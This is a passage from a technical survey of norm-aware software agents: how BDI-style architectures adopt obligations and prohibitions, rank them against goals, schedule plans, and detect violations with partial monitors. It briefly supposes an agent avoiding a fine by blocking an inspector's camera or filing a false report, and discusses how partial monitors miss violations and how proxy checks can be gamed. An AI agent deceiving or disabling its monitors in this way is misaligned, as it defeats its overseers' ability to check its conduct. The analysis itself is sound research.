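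Degrees let the agent respond gradually as evidence comes in, but the same number can represent very different situations. Criado and colleagues allow the degree of a norm to stand for the reputation of whoever reported it, the extent to which others accept it, or its expected utility. An agent should react differently to a doubtful report of a vital rule and a reliable report of a trivial one, yet both could receive 0.4. Multiplying degrees adds to the ambiguity, since 0.32 could also come from an unimportant norm, rated 0.32, whose activation condition the agent is sure about.

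The architecture also limits how strongly a norm can change a desire. In the version with separate positive and negative desires, the two degrees for any proposition *p* must satisfy:

δ⁺(*p*) + δ⁻(*p*) ≤ 1

Here δ⁺ is how much the agent wants *p*, and δ⁻ is how much it rejects *p*. If a fireman rejects leaving the building to degree 0.8, an obligation to leave can give the fireman a desire to leave of at most 0.2, unless the rejection weakens.

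### Choosing norms by coherence

When several norms are active, Criado and colleagues use coherence to decide which of them the agent will obey, drawing on Paul Thagard's theory of how pieces of information support or oppose one another. The agent builds a graph whose nodes are its beliefs, desires, intentions and active norms. Links are positive between items that fit together and negative between items that conflict, and each link has a weight that expresses its strength. The agent then divides the nodes into accepted and rejected ones. A positive link is satisfied if both its nodes are in the same group, and a negative link if they are in different groups. The best division is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total absolute weight.

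Suppose the robot has a desire *d* to keep the tenants content. Norm *a* obliges it to vacuum the lobby at 7:30, and norm *b* forbids noise before nine. Let the link between *d* and *a* have weight 0.2, the link between *d* and *b* weight 0.5, and the link between the two norms weight −0.6. If the robot keeps its desire, it has four options:

| Accepted | Rejected | Satisfied links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
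| *d*, *a*, *b* | none | *d*–*a*, *d*–*b* | 0.7 |
| *d*, *a* | *b* | *d*–*a*, *a*–*b* | 0.8 |
| *d*, *b* | *a* | *d*–*b*, *a*–*b* | 1.1 |
| *d* | *a*, *b* | none | 0 |

The robot obeys the rule about noise and leaves the lobby for later. It had to keep *d* fixed because swapping the accepted and rejected sides does not change the total, so it cannot use the total alone to decide which side to accept. Trying every division also takes more computation as norms are added, since each one doubles the number of options, and twenty norms produce more than a million.

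After this choice, bridge rules derive new desires from the norms that the agent has decided to obey. Criado and colleagues call this step "norm internalization", but in the four steps above it is goal formation. Under the rule that activates a norm, the agent weighs the norm's sanction and reward when judging whether compliance is convenient, so a desire produced this way may depend entirely on a fine. Coherence could support internalisation in the stronger sense if the norm had enough positive links to the agent's other desires that the agent would still accept it without the link to the fine. For example, the agent would still accept the noise rule because it desires contented tenants.

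### Obeying only to avoid a fine

A robot might clean the lobby solely because its owner would otherwise be fined. It has the goal of a clean lobby, and achieving that goal fulfils the norm, so this is norm adoption as defined here. But the robot has this goal only as a means of avoiding the fine, which it could also do by blocking the inspector's camera or sending a false report. If either became easier than cleaning, the robot would have no reason to go on cleaning.

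So this robot has the goal of cleaning the lobby, which the norm requires, but not the goal of complying with the norm. Another robot that doesn't know about the rule might clean the lobby because it likes clean floors. It has the same goal as the fined robot but hasn't adopted the norm.

One way to test whether an agent has internalised a norm is to abolish the fine and see whether the agent still complies. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent passes, because once it has accepted the 8:00 obligation, `n2_start` posts the goal every morning without checking the penalty. But it would be odd to call this agent deeply attached to the norm. It continues because its program doesn't connect the goal to its reason for accepting the norm. An agent that has internalised a norm should persist because it has a motive other than avoiding the fine, not because it cannot reconsider. To tell these cases apart, a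 designer has to inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its behaviour.

The distinction hardly matters for many purposes. If inspections are reliable, a building manager gets a clean lobby either way. It starts to matter when inspections are patchy or the agent is capable enough to interfere with them.

### Adopting a prohibition as a goal

Kollingbaum and Norman describe prohibitions in NoA as restricting behaviour, but in their work on norm adoption they also describe them as motivating an agent to refrain from certain actions. Refraining is an awkward goal for a BDI agent. Its goals are usually achievement goals, which it pursues until it reaches some state and then drops. A robot that must stay out of a classified room during an audit has not finished staying out until the audit ends. There is also no obvious plan body for not entering a room.

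A maintenance goal fits better. An agent with such a goal tries to keep a condition true over a period. A simple version acts whenever the condition fails:

```
+audit_begun : at(classified_room) <- !leave(classified_room).
+at(classified_room) : audit_begun <- !leave(classified_room).
```

These plans get the robot out if it is in the room when the audit begins, which plan suppression cannot do. They also get it out if it enters later, but by then it has already broken the norm. Reacting to failure can shorten a forbidden state, such as being in the room, but cannot undo the forbidden act of entering it.

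To prevent the violation, the agent has to look ahead and reject any plan that would make the condition false. It could do this with a meta-goal, which governs how it selects its other goals and plans. An example is "do not choose a plan that enters the classified room". If the agent always follows the meta-goal, the result is equivalent to plan filtering.

An agent under a graded prohibition can still do the forbidden thing if the alternatives are worse. In n-BDI a prohibition can produce a negative desire, and by the inequality above, a rejection of 0.8 limits any desire for the forbidden state to 0.2. A robot with this kind of goal would normally stay out of the classified room, but it could go in to put out a fire.

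## Adopted obligations in competition with the agent's own goals

Once the cleaning robot has adopted the goal of a clean lobby by eight o'clock, that goal competes for time with the robot's other goals, which may include vacuuming the fourth floor for a tenant or recharging its battery. Meneguzzi and Luck's method posts the goal and leaves the choice among goals to the selection functions the programmer has written. Other designs resolve the conflict by ranking either whole categories, such as "obligations" and "desires", or each goal and norm separately.

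### BOID: ranking categories

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component holds rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". For example, an obligation rule might be "if the agent goes to a conference, it must stay within its budget".

The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions one at a time to build a set called an extension. A rule is applicable if its condition is already in the extension and the opposite of its conclusion is not. When several rules are applicable, the agent uses the one with the highest priority. This order settles conflicts because a conclusion added early can block a later rule.

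An agent type is an order of the four components. There are 24 possible orders, and Broersen and colleagues keep the six in which beliefs come first. An agent that applied its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. It could conclude that it was going on a long vacation even though it had reason to believe it couldn't get time off work.

The letters of an agent type's name give its order of priority, so a BIOD agent applies beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if its desires come first. If intentions come before both, the agent is also "simple-minded", or stable. A stable social agent can still violate an obligation, for example by missing an obligatory family visit because it already intends to be at a conference that weekend.

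One of their examples, slightly rewritten here, concerns a traveller whose secretary has already booked an expensive ticket:

```
B1:  true                             ->  expensive_ticket
B2:  expensive_ticket, within_budget  ->  not good_hotel
B3:  expensive_ticket, good_hotel     ->  not within_budget
I1:  true                             ->  conference
O1:  conference                       ->  within_budget
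D1:  true                             ->  good_hotel
```

The traveller can stay within the budget or stay in a good hotel, but cannot do both. Two agent types reach different results:

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 adds `expensive_ticket` | B1 adds `expensive_ticket` |
| 2 | I1 adds `conference` | I1 adds `conference` |
| 3 | O1 adds `within_budget` | D1 adds `good_hotel` |
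| 4 | B2 adds `not good_hotel` | B3 adds `not within_budget` |
| 5 | D1 is blocked | O1 is blocked |

In step 4 the social agent returns to its beliefs before considering anything else. If it skipped this step, it would accept the budget and then the good hotel, because nothing in the extension would contradict the hotel yet.

Some consequences appear only after the agent has made a choice. Broersen and colleagues take an example from Dignum and co-authors in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. Al must also tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. This duty arises only once Al has decided against Bob, but it should influence the decision, because the harm to Al from not telling Bob may exceed the value of the task. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete extensions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list some ways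 to select, including at random, but say all have drawbacks and leave the question open.

Ranking by category is crude because each of these types puts every rule in one component before every rule in another. A social agent therefore gives up even its strongest desire for its most trivial obligation when the two conflict. The rules also contain no sanctions or durations, so the agent cannot tell that a violation would bring only a light sanction or that it has time for both jobs.

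Sadri, Stathis and Toni make the order more flexible in *Normative KGP Agents*. KGP ("knowledge, goals, plan") is a logic-based relative of BDI. The agent stores goals from norms separately from its personal goals, and it keeps a list of things to avoid because of prohibitions. Preference rules then decide between incompatible items. A responsible agent has a rule that any social action outranks any personal one, and a selfish agent has the reverse. Programmers can attach conditions to these rules, so the agent's priorities can change with its situation.

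In one of Sadri and colleagues' examples, an agent called John has £600 and plans to upgrade his computer by buying a new one for £500. He then receives a £150 parking fine and works out that he cannot afford both. If John is responsible, he drops that plan and pays the fine, but he still has the goal of upgrading and can look for another plan, such as buying a cheaper hard disk. So an agent may be able to meet an obligation by changing how it pursues its own goal, without giving the goal up.

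### N-2APL: ranking single goals and sanctions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, rank goals and norms individually and take time into account. Their language, N-2APL, extends an existing BDI language called 2APL. An organisation outside the agent announces each obligation or prohibition in one of these forms:

obligation(ι, *o*, *d*, *s*)

prohibition(ι, *p*, *s*)

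Under the obligation, agent ι must bring about state *o* by deadline *d* or incur sanction *s*. Under the prohibition, it incurs *s* each time it brings about state *p*.

The agent adopts the obligation as a goal with a deadline, written *o* : *d*, the same form as its own goals. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding *s*. Like the robot that cleans only to avoid a fine, the agent need not want *o* for its own sake.

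The agent stores a prohibition of *p* as a constraint rather than a goal, again with a priority that depends on the sanction, and checks plans against it. A plan violates the prohibition if *p* is among the declared effects of the plan's actions. The agent rejects such a plan if the prohibition has a higher priority than the goal the plan serves, so a high-priority prohibition works much like a plan filter. Otherwise the agent can carry out the plan and accept the sanction.

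The programmer sets the order of priorities. Ranking every obligation above every personal goal produces a social agent in BOID's sense, but the programmer can also rank some goals above obligations and others below. For example, a reviewer could rank a family emergency above a conference review, and the review above tidying a desk.

Each plan in N-2APL is also assumed to have a fixed duration that is known in advance. Some plans are "atomic", which here means that the agent cannot carry out two of them at once. Reviewing a paper is atomic because it needs the reviewer's full attention. Non-atomic plans can run alongside other plans, so the reviewer can eat a sandwich on a train while reading a paper.

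### Which plans the agent keeps

A set of plans is feasible if it meets three conditions:

- Every plan can finish by its deadline.
- No two atomic plans overlap.
- If an atomic plan is already running, no other atomic plan starts until it has finished.

For a plan π, finishing on time means:

ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π)

Here ne(π) is the time at which the plan will next execute, et(π) is the total time it needs, ex(π) is the time it has already spent executing, and dl(π) is its deadline.

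Feasibility concerns only time. To take priorities into account, Alechina and colleagues define a preference-maximal set. It is a feasible selection from the candidate plans in which the agent has an acceptable reason for leaving out each of the others. There are three acceptable reasons:

- The plan cannot meet its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit together with some of the selected plans, all of which have the same priority or a higher one.
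- It violates a prohibition of the same priority or a higher one.

This means the agent never drops a plan merely to make room for less important ones. But the definition restricts only what the agent may leave out, so taken literally, it would allow a selection that includes a plan violating a very important prohibition. The scheduling algorithm prevents this with a separate check.

The algorithm goes through the plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It accepts a non-atomic plan if the agent can start it immediately and finish on time. It inserts an atomic plan by deadline among the atomic plans already accepted, and keeps it only if they can all still finish on time. Deadline order is sufficient because it meets all the deadlines whenever any order can. The algorithm also rejects any plan that violates a higher-priority prohibition.

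Alechina and colleagues use the example of a conference reviewer to illustrate the problem. The durations and deadlines below are invented, and larger numbers mean higher priority. The reviewer is also prohibited, with priority 5, from showing manuscripts to anyone else.

| Plan | Priority | Hours needed | Deadline, in hours from now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | 7 | 3 | 4 | Keep, hours 0–3 |
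| Review for the main conference | 6 | 4 | 8 | Keep, hours 3–7 |
| Review for workshop A | 4 | 2 | 6 | Drop |
| Review for workshop B | 3 | 2 | 10 | Keep, hours 7–9 |
| Have a student review for workshop C | 2 | 1 | 12 | Drop |
| Run the washing machine | 1 | 2 | 12 | Keep, hours 0–2 |

The last two plans are non-atomic, and the others are atomic.

The emergency and the main review fit together. The review for workshop A has an earlier deadline than the main review, so the algorithm tries to place it between them. The main review would then finish at hour 9, an hour late, so the algorithm drops the review for workshop A. The review for workshop B goes after the main review and finishes at hour 9, in time for its deadline.

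The reviewer writes for workshop B and neglects the more important workshop A. This is reasonable, because dropping B would not make room for A. There is time for the student's review, but that plan involves showing someone the manuscript, and the prohibition against doing so has higher priority. If asking a student were the reviewer's only plan for the main conference review, with priority 6, the algorithm would keep it and the reviewer would accept the sanction. The algorithm would also keep the plan if it had the same priority as the prohibition.

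The published pseudocode contains an error that would disrupt this schedule. While testing workshop A, it moves the start of the main review from hour 3 to hour 5 to make room, but it does not move the review back after rejecting A. The reviewer would then wait two hours after the emergency and miss the main deadline. The accompanying proof describes the intended rule, which leaves the existing schedule unchanged when a new plan does not fit. A programmer can implement this rule by calculating the new start times on a copy of the schedule.

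### How much computation the choice takes

A preference-maximal set is not always optimal. Alechina and colleagues call a feasible set optimal if it contains the greatest number of high-priority plans or, when priorities are numerical values, if it has the greatest total priority. They show that finding an optimal set is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Their argument uses the special case in which all plans have the same deadline. Choosing among the plans is then the 0–1 knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. The time until the deadline corresponds to the weight limit, each plan's duration to an item's weight, and each plan's priority to an item's value.

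Finding a preference-maximal set is much easier. The algorithm takes quadratic time, so doubling the number of plans roughly quadruples the running time. This is fast enough for an agent to rerun the algorithm whenever it considers a new plan.

Alechina and colleagues use three atomic plans of equal priority, π₁, π₂ and π₃, to show what the agent gives up in return. π₂ and π₃ are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with π₁. The only optimal set is {π₂, π₃}, yet {π₁} is also preference-maximal, because π₁ has the same priority as the plans it excludes.

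Suppose these are three workshop reviews, all due in four hours. π₁ takes four hours, and the others take two hours each. If the agent happens to consider π₁ first, it writes one review and incurs two sanctions, when it could have written two and incurred one. The loss could be larger, since one long review could displace ten short ones. The loss occurs only when plans have equal priority, because if every plan had a different priority, considering them in descending order would already produce the best set on this kind of scale.

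The fast algorithm depends on several restrictions, the most important being that prohibitions in N-2APL have no deadline and so never expire. Alechina and colleagues prove that if prohibitions had real-time deadlines, even finding a preference-maximal set would be intractable. A plan forbidden until two o'clock, for example, would have two o'clock as its earliest start time. Scheduling tasks that have both earliest start times and deadlines is NP-complete in the strong sense. Unless P = NP, it has no approximation scheme that runs in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the required precision.

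N-2APL therefore leaves out the temporary prohibitions that plan suppression handles. A robot barred from a classified room until an audit ends at three o'clock could not schedule a visit for just after three.

Three more theorems concern how plans run. The agent either loses its guarantee of a preference-maximal set or faces an intractable scheduling problem if atomic steps can occur inside longer plans, if atomic plans cannot run at the same time as non-atomic ones, or if actions in the outside world must run one at a time. In the last case, for example, a plan's duration depends on which other plans are running. Winikoff and colleagues list fixed, known durations among N-2APL's assumptions, but a cleaning robot in a busy building could rarely be sure how long its plans would take.

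### N-Jason: using existing plans for unfamiliar norms

*N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) adds norm-aware scheduling to Jason and deals with obligations that the programmer did not foresee. According to the paper, programmers commonly write plans for the norms they expect the agent to encounter and rank these plans above its ordinary ones. An agent built this way has no plan for an unfamiliar norm, so it ignores the norm and may incur a sanction.

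Lee and colleagues also object that ranking normative plans above ordinary plans takes away the agent's autonomy, because norms become hard constraints that the agent cannot violate in favour of its own goals. This objection applies to social agents in BOID, to responsible KGP agents with a fixed preference for social goals, and to N-2APL agents if the programmer ranks every obligation and prohibition above every personal goal. It does not apply to an agent that ranks each norm separately, because that agent can put a minor norm below an important goal.

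When an N-Jason agent receives an obligation, it looks for a plan written specifically for that obligation. If it has none, it extracts the required act and looks for an ordinary plan that would perform it. Lee and colleagues imagine robots serving beer in a pub when a fire alarm goes off. Each robot receives this message:

obl(at(0, 0), 115, 100)

The obligation requires the robot to be at the exit, position (0, 0), by time 115, and has priority 100. The robot has no plan for fire alarms, but it can leave the building using its plan for moving to any position, which has the trigger `+!at(X, Y)`. The obligation outranks the drink orders, whose priorities are 10 and 20.

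If an agent has both a personal goal and an obligation to do the same thing, it keeps them as separate intentions. For example, moving to a certain position might have priority 5 as a personal goal and priority 10 as an obligation, with a different deadline for each. If the agent merged the two, it could not weigh the norm against its own interests.

N-Jason is slightly stricter than N-2APL about prohibitions. An N-Jason agent rejects a plan that violates a prohibition unless the plan has a higher priority, so it rejects the plan even when the two priorities are equal.

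Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can recognise only obligations expressed in the vocabulary of its own plans. If the alarm had used a different name for moving to a position, the robot would have ignored it. The strategy for dealing with norms is also built into the interpreter, so a programmer cannot write rules for when the agent should deliberately misbehave. This is a little awkward for a design meant to protect autonomy, although the agent can still violate norms when its priorities favour doing so. The advantage of the design is that older agents with no code for handling norms can become norm-aware without being rewritten. Lee and colleagues implemented N-Jason but left evaluating its performance to later work.

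### Ordinal priorities or numerical utilities

The priorities in N-2APL are ordinal, meaning only their order matters. The agent prefers avoiding one higher-ranked sanction to avoiding any number of lower-ranked ones. For example, a reviewer could let fifty workshop reviews lapse to save one review for the main conference.

Alechina and colleagues choose this ordinal scale partly because sanctions can be hard to compare precisely. A reviewer may know that a late review for a major conference does more damage than one for a workshop, but not whether it does as much damage as two late workshop reviews. The scale also suits their algorithm, which never gives up a more important plan for several less important ones. With numerical values, that could be a mistake. If the conference review were worth 6, and three workshop reviews worth 4 each could be written in the same time, the agent should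 write the workshop reviews, for a total of 12.

Numerical utilities allow such trade-offs, but finding the selection of plans with the highest total utility is then NP-complete. This matters less for an agent with only a few plans, because a computer can quickly check all 1,024 possible selections from ten candidates. For a small agent, whether the utilities are meaningful usually matters more.

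In *NBDI*, Neto, da Silva and de Lucena describe an agent that gives each norm one score for fulfilling it and another for violating it. The first score reflects the norm's rewards and whether the norm helps or hinders the agent's desires, and the second reflects the punishments. The agent prefers to fulfil the norm unless violating it has a higher score.

Their example concerns the evacuation of aid workers, and every relevant desire, reward and punishment counts as one point:

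| Norm | Score for fulfilling | Score for violating |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the workers | +3 | −1 |
| Do not evacuate the workers in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

The agent would prefer to fulfil all three norms, but in bad weather it cannot both evacuate the workers and leave them where they are. Evacuating them scores 3 − 2 = 1, and leaving them scores −1 − 1 = −2. It therefore evacuates them and looks for a plan that does not use helicopters.

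Once the agent has decided to fulfil a norm, an obligation adds one point to the priority of a matching desire or plan, and a prohibition subtracts one. Under this algorithm, a forbidden desire can still rank highest if its initial priority was high enough, although Yan and colleagues' survey describes NBDI agents as selecting only desires that comply with their norms.

Whether the agent evacuates the workers depends heavily on the weights. The reward of extra troops counts as much as evacuating the workers. If each of the two punishments for evacuating them in bad weather counted as three points instead of one, evacuating would score 3 − 6 = −3, and the agent would leave the workers in danger. NBDI avoids N-2APL's scheduling problem because it scores norms individually and compares conflicting ones in pairs, but it also ignores how long anything takes.

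Sadri and colleagues let the programmer decide how a KGP agent compares its goals. The agent's preference rules can rank one kind of goal above another, or they can compare utilities, including rewards for meeting obligations and sanctions for breaking prohibitions. Comparing utilities is fairly easy when everything at stake has a common unit, as John's fine and his computer do. A reviewer would find it much harder to assign comparable utilities to a family emergency and being blacklisted by a conference.

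## How violations are foreseen and detected

To filter out, rank or reschedule a plan because of a norm, an agent must be able to tell that the plan would violate the norm. It makes this judgement before acting, while it can still choose another plan. It may also check afterwards whether it has violated a norm, for example because another norm then requires it to pay a fine. Someone outside the agent, such as a building manager, may run a monitor that checks the agent's behaviour independently. The agent's check uses its plans and beliefs, while the monitor uses sensor data, so the two can produce different results for the same act.

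### Conditions for fulfilment and violation

Meneguzzi and colleagues define fulfilment and violation over a sequence of belief bases, Bel₁, Bel₂ and so on. A belief base is everything the agent believes at one moment, and the action γᵢ₊₁ turns Belᵢ into Belᵢ₊₁. For a norm with target φ that is in force at Belᵢ, the next step can have these results:

| Norm | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to do action φ | Fulfilled | γᵢ₊₁ matches φ |
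| Obligation to bring about state φ | Fulfilled | φ follows from Belᵢ₊₁ |
| Prohibition on action φ | Violated | γᵢ₊₁ matches φ |
| Prohibition on state φ | Violated | φ follows from Belᵢ₊₁ |

The values of the variables must also fall within any limits set in the norm. If an obligation requires help from floors 2 to 4, sending a robot from floor 5 does not fulfil it. The agent violates an obligation if it expires unfulfilled, and fulfils a prohibition if it expires without a violation. These conditions cover obligations to reach a state at least once, but not obligations to maintain it.

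The agent starts checking for violations of a norm in the belief base after the one that activates it. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that an agent may have no control over the circumstances that bring a norm into force, and becomes responsible for complying once it knows that the norm is active. A robot that is in the classified room when the audit begins therefore has one step to leave before it violates a prohibition on being there. The agent also checks the belief base in which the norm expires, so an action that fulfils an obligation and ends it at the same moment is in time, and a forbidden action is a violation even if it also ends the prohibition.

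The published algorithm is more lenient than this definition in one case, because it checks only newly added beliefs for forbidden states. If the robot enters the classified room before the audit and stays there until the audit ends, it adds no new belief about its location during the audit, so the algorithm finds no violation and eventually records the prohibition as fulfilled. A programmer can correct this by checking the whole belief base, as the algorithm already does for obligations.

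### Why a violated obligation takes longer to detect

A single forbidden act violates a prohibition, so the agent can record the violation at once. It can record the prohibition as fulfilled only when the prohibition expires, because it might still commit a forbidden act before then. With an obligation, the agent can record fulfilment as soon as it does what is required, but it has to wait until the obligation expires to record a violation.

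The wording of a rule can affect when a violation becomes detectable. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) express the same speed limit as a prohibition and as an obligation. A car must keep to 60 mph between positions 1 and 3 on a ring road, and its only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. The prohibition forbids it to be at position 2 doing 70 or 80 before it reaches position 3. The obligation requires it to be at position 2 doing 60 before it reaches position 3. A car that passes position 2 at 70 violates the prohibition there, but does not violate the obligation until position 3. A traffic authority that wants to stop the car between positions 2 and 3 would need the prohibition.

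This asymmetry also limits what an agent can learn from a single plan. If the plan ends while a prohibition is still in force, the agent knows only that this plan did not violate it. An obligation that is still in force when the plan ends may be fulfilled by a later plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues count a plan as complying with a prohibition unless the plan violates it, and with an obligation only if the plan fulfils it. By this standard, a plan for recharging the battery does not comply with an obligation to clean the lobby by eight, even if the robot has time to do both.

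Once the agent has recorded a violated prohibition or a fulfilled obligation, it never needs to check that norm again. The conditions in the table require only that a certain step exists somewhere in the agent's history, and later steps cannot remove it. A prohibition that has not been violated so far may still be violated at the next step. When a norm expires, the agent can settle the remaining cases, since no later step can affect them. Each activation of a norm receives its own identifier, so a record about today's meeting does not affect the prohibition during tomorrow's.

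Stopping the check after the first violation saves computation, but the agent then misses repeated violations, each of which brings a new sanction in N-2APL. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, a conference forbids papers of more than eight pages and can reject every overlong paper an author submits. An agent that submitted three such papers but stopped checking after the first violation would expect only one rejection.

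### Reading a plan or simulating it

The simplest way to foresee a violation is to read the plan. Plan suppression searches it for forbidden actions, and N-2APL searches it for forbidden effects. Neither method considers the order of the steps, and both compare the plan with prohibitions already in force.

Suppose the cleaning robot must not vacuum a room while the floor is wet:

⟨F vacuum(Room), wet(Room), dry(Room), n3⟩

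Its library contains this plan:

```
+!deep_clean(Room) : true <- mop(Room); vacuum(Room); blow_dry(Room).
```

If the floor of room 3 is dry at the start, no prohibition is in force there, and reading the plan reveals no violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues instead simulate the plan on a copy of the agent's beliefs. After each step, the agent applies the action's declared effects, activates and deactivates norms as needed, and records any violation or fulfilment:

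| Simulated step | Floor of room 3 | Prohibition on vacuuming it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Dry | Not in force | Empty |
| `mop(room3)` | Wet | In force | Empty |
| `vacuum(room3)` | Wet | In force | Violated |
| `blow_dry(room3)` | Dry | Expired | Violated |

The plan activates the norm that it then violates. Comparing only the beginning and end of the plan would also miss the violation, because the floor is dry both times. The same thing happens in the flood example, where isolating one area makes the next one unsafe just before the plan evacuates people there.

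An agent that used plan suppression would discover the problem only after mopping, then drop the intention and leave the floor wet. A more cautious scan could compare the plan with every norm the agent has accepted, including inactive ones. This would catch the plan above but also reject a harmless plan that vacuums first and mops afterwards. Scanning can produce false alarms with active norms too. If the floor is already wet, a plan that dries it and then vacuums contains a currently forbidden action, but simulation shows that the prohibition will have expired by the time the agent vacuums.

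Simulation requires more information from the programmer, who must list the beliefs each action adds and deletes and give a condition that picks out what the action affects. For example, evacuating an area moves everyone the agent believes to be there. The agent also needs the norms' activation conditions, which an N-2APL agent doesn't have because the organisation announces a prohibition only once it applies.

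In Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition, when the simulation reaches a subgoal, it selects a plan using the simulated beliefs at that point and continues through that plan's steps. It can therefore find a forbidden action in the subgoal's plan, which a search of the top-level plan misses. However, the agent may later choose a different plan for the subgoal if its beliefs have changed. If the simulation finds no plan for the subgoal, it inserts an action with no effects and continues. A plan that will fail halfway may therefore appear to comply with a prohibition, or to fulfil an obligation through steps the agent will never reach.

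The published pseudocode for simulation omits parts of the definition. It goes through only the plan's action steps and leaves out the call that adds each action's effects to the simulated beliefs. A programmer has to add that call, or mopping will never activate the prohibition.

Simulation also takes more computation. Plan suppression searches the library once when a norm is activated, whereas simulation examines every applicable plan instance each time the agent chooses a plan. The agent can reduce the work by simulating steps shared by several instances only once. If it rejects any plan that violates a norm, it can also stop simulating a plan at the first violation.

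An outside enforcer can look ahead too. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues study when and how an enforcer can restrict agents' behaviour if it can look only a limited number of steps ahead. They point out that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice.

### Inferring an action from its effects

After acting, an agent can normally check for forbidden actions by consulting its own record of what it did. Meneguzzi and colleagues also describe a way to infer the action from the change in the agent's beliefs. An action counts as executed if all the beliefs it should add are present afterwards and all those it should delete are absent.

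This method can attribute an effect to the wrong action. Suppose vacuuming and sweeping have the same declared effect, `clean(Room)`, and vacuuming is forbidden during a meeting in room 3. If the robot sweeps the room during the meeting, the belief `clean(room3)` appears and the agent wrongly records a vacuuming violation.

Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one action can count as another if both have effectively the same result. But this undermines one of their reasons for having norms about actions, because an agent that judges actions only by their effects cannot distinguish using heroin from using prescribed morphine.

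They say that an agent evaluating its own plans can avoid the problem by looking for the action's name in the plan body. However, their pseudocode uses the same norm-updating routine for simulated and real actions. Because that routine infers actions from changes in belief, it could reject the sweeping plan before the robot had done anything. Passing the action's name to the routine would solve this.

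### Monitoring from outside

A sanction can influence an agent only if someone detects the violation. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* makes this the starting point of a monitoring framework that Modgil, Oren and colleagues first presented in 2009. Observers report relevant events, and a separate monitor uses these reports to judge whether norms are being met. It follows a transition network for each norm, which is a diagram of the norm's possible statuses with arrows that show which reports change one status into another.

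For the ban on vacuuming during meetings, the network could start at "inactive" and move to "in force" when the booking system reports that a meeting has begun. It then moves to "violated" if a microphone picks up the vacuum cleaner, or to "fulfilled" if the meeting ends first. The monitor does not need access to the robot's beliefs or plans, so it can work with agents from different companies.

A monitor needs to receive the relevant reports. Criado and Such note in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that most monitoring systems are built on the assumption that they can observe every action, which is often too expensive or impossible. Traffic authorities install speed cameras at only a few locations, and legal authorities cannot watch black-market sales directly but may detect the money laundering that follows.

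Partial observation sharpens the difference between prohibitions and obligations. One observation can prove that an agent performed an action, and so violated a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation. Criado and Such's monitor can prove that nobody performed the action only if it has established what every agent did during that step. Otherwise, it leaves the norm's status unknown.

### What a monitor can do with partial information

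One response is to combine several monitors. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout use logic to analyse different types of monitor and study how a combination can detect violations that each monitor would miss alone. In the cleaning example, a microphone in the corridor may detect that a vacuum cleaner is running but not where, while a camera shows which room the robot is in but not whether the vacuum cleaner is on. Together they can establish that the robot is vacuuming room 3.

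Extra monitors cost money, so *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies which monitors to deploy when the budget is limited and each covers only part of the environment. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) challenges the assumptions that monitoring is free and that monitors have unlimited resources.

Alechina and colleagues keep the monitor and change the norm. They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. Two histories look the same to the monitor if they give the same answers at every step. It then has three possible verdicts:

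- **Violation**, if every history that looks like the actual one violates the norm.
- **No violation**, if none of them does.
- **Undefined**, if some do and some do not.

Suppose a speed camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70 mph. Under a 60 mph limit, it can establish that a car going 80 is speeding. It cannot distinguish 60 from 70, so its result for either speed is undefined.

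To avoid undefined verdicts, Alechina and colleagues replace the norm with one that the monitor can check perfectly. For any condition φ, let φ⁻ be the broadest observable condition that guarantees φ, and let φ⁺ be the narrowest observable condition that φ guarantees. With activation condition *c*, target φ and deadline *d*, the replacements are:

| Type of norm | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
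| Prohibition | (*c*, P(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, P(φ⁻), *d*⁺) |
| Obligation | (*c*, O(φ), *d*) | (*c*⁻, O(φ⁺), *d*⁻) |

Every change makes the norm harder to violate. The replacement norm applies in fewer situations. A replacement prohibition also forbids less and may end sooner, while a replacement obligation is easier to fulfil and may have a later deadline. In the speed camera example, the prohibition on driving at 70 or 80 at position 2 becomes a prohibition on exceeding 70 there.

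Alechina and colleagues prove that any violation of the replacement norm also violates the original, so the monitor never punishes a compliant agent. They also prove that no other replacement with this guarantee catches more violations. The replacement still misses some violations of the original, such as the driver doing 70. The method also takes exponential time in the worst case, because it considers combinations of answers to the monitor's yes-or-no queries, and ten queries allow 1,024 combinations.

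The new norm may be a poor substitute for the original. One of their examples is a university rule that lecturers must return feedback to students by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether the feedback is good, but it can check that the message includes a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assignment. A lecturer could pass this check by sending grades with useless comments that are long enough.

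### Reconstructing actions that nobody saw

Criado and Such leave the norm and the monitor unchanged and infer what the monitor did not observe. They argue this is necessary when the norm is a law or contract that the monitor's operator cannot change. In their example, three robots move between offices a to f, and no robot may enter an office that is occupied at the start of the step. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e.

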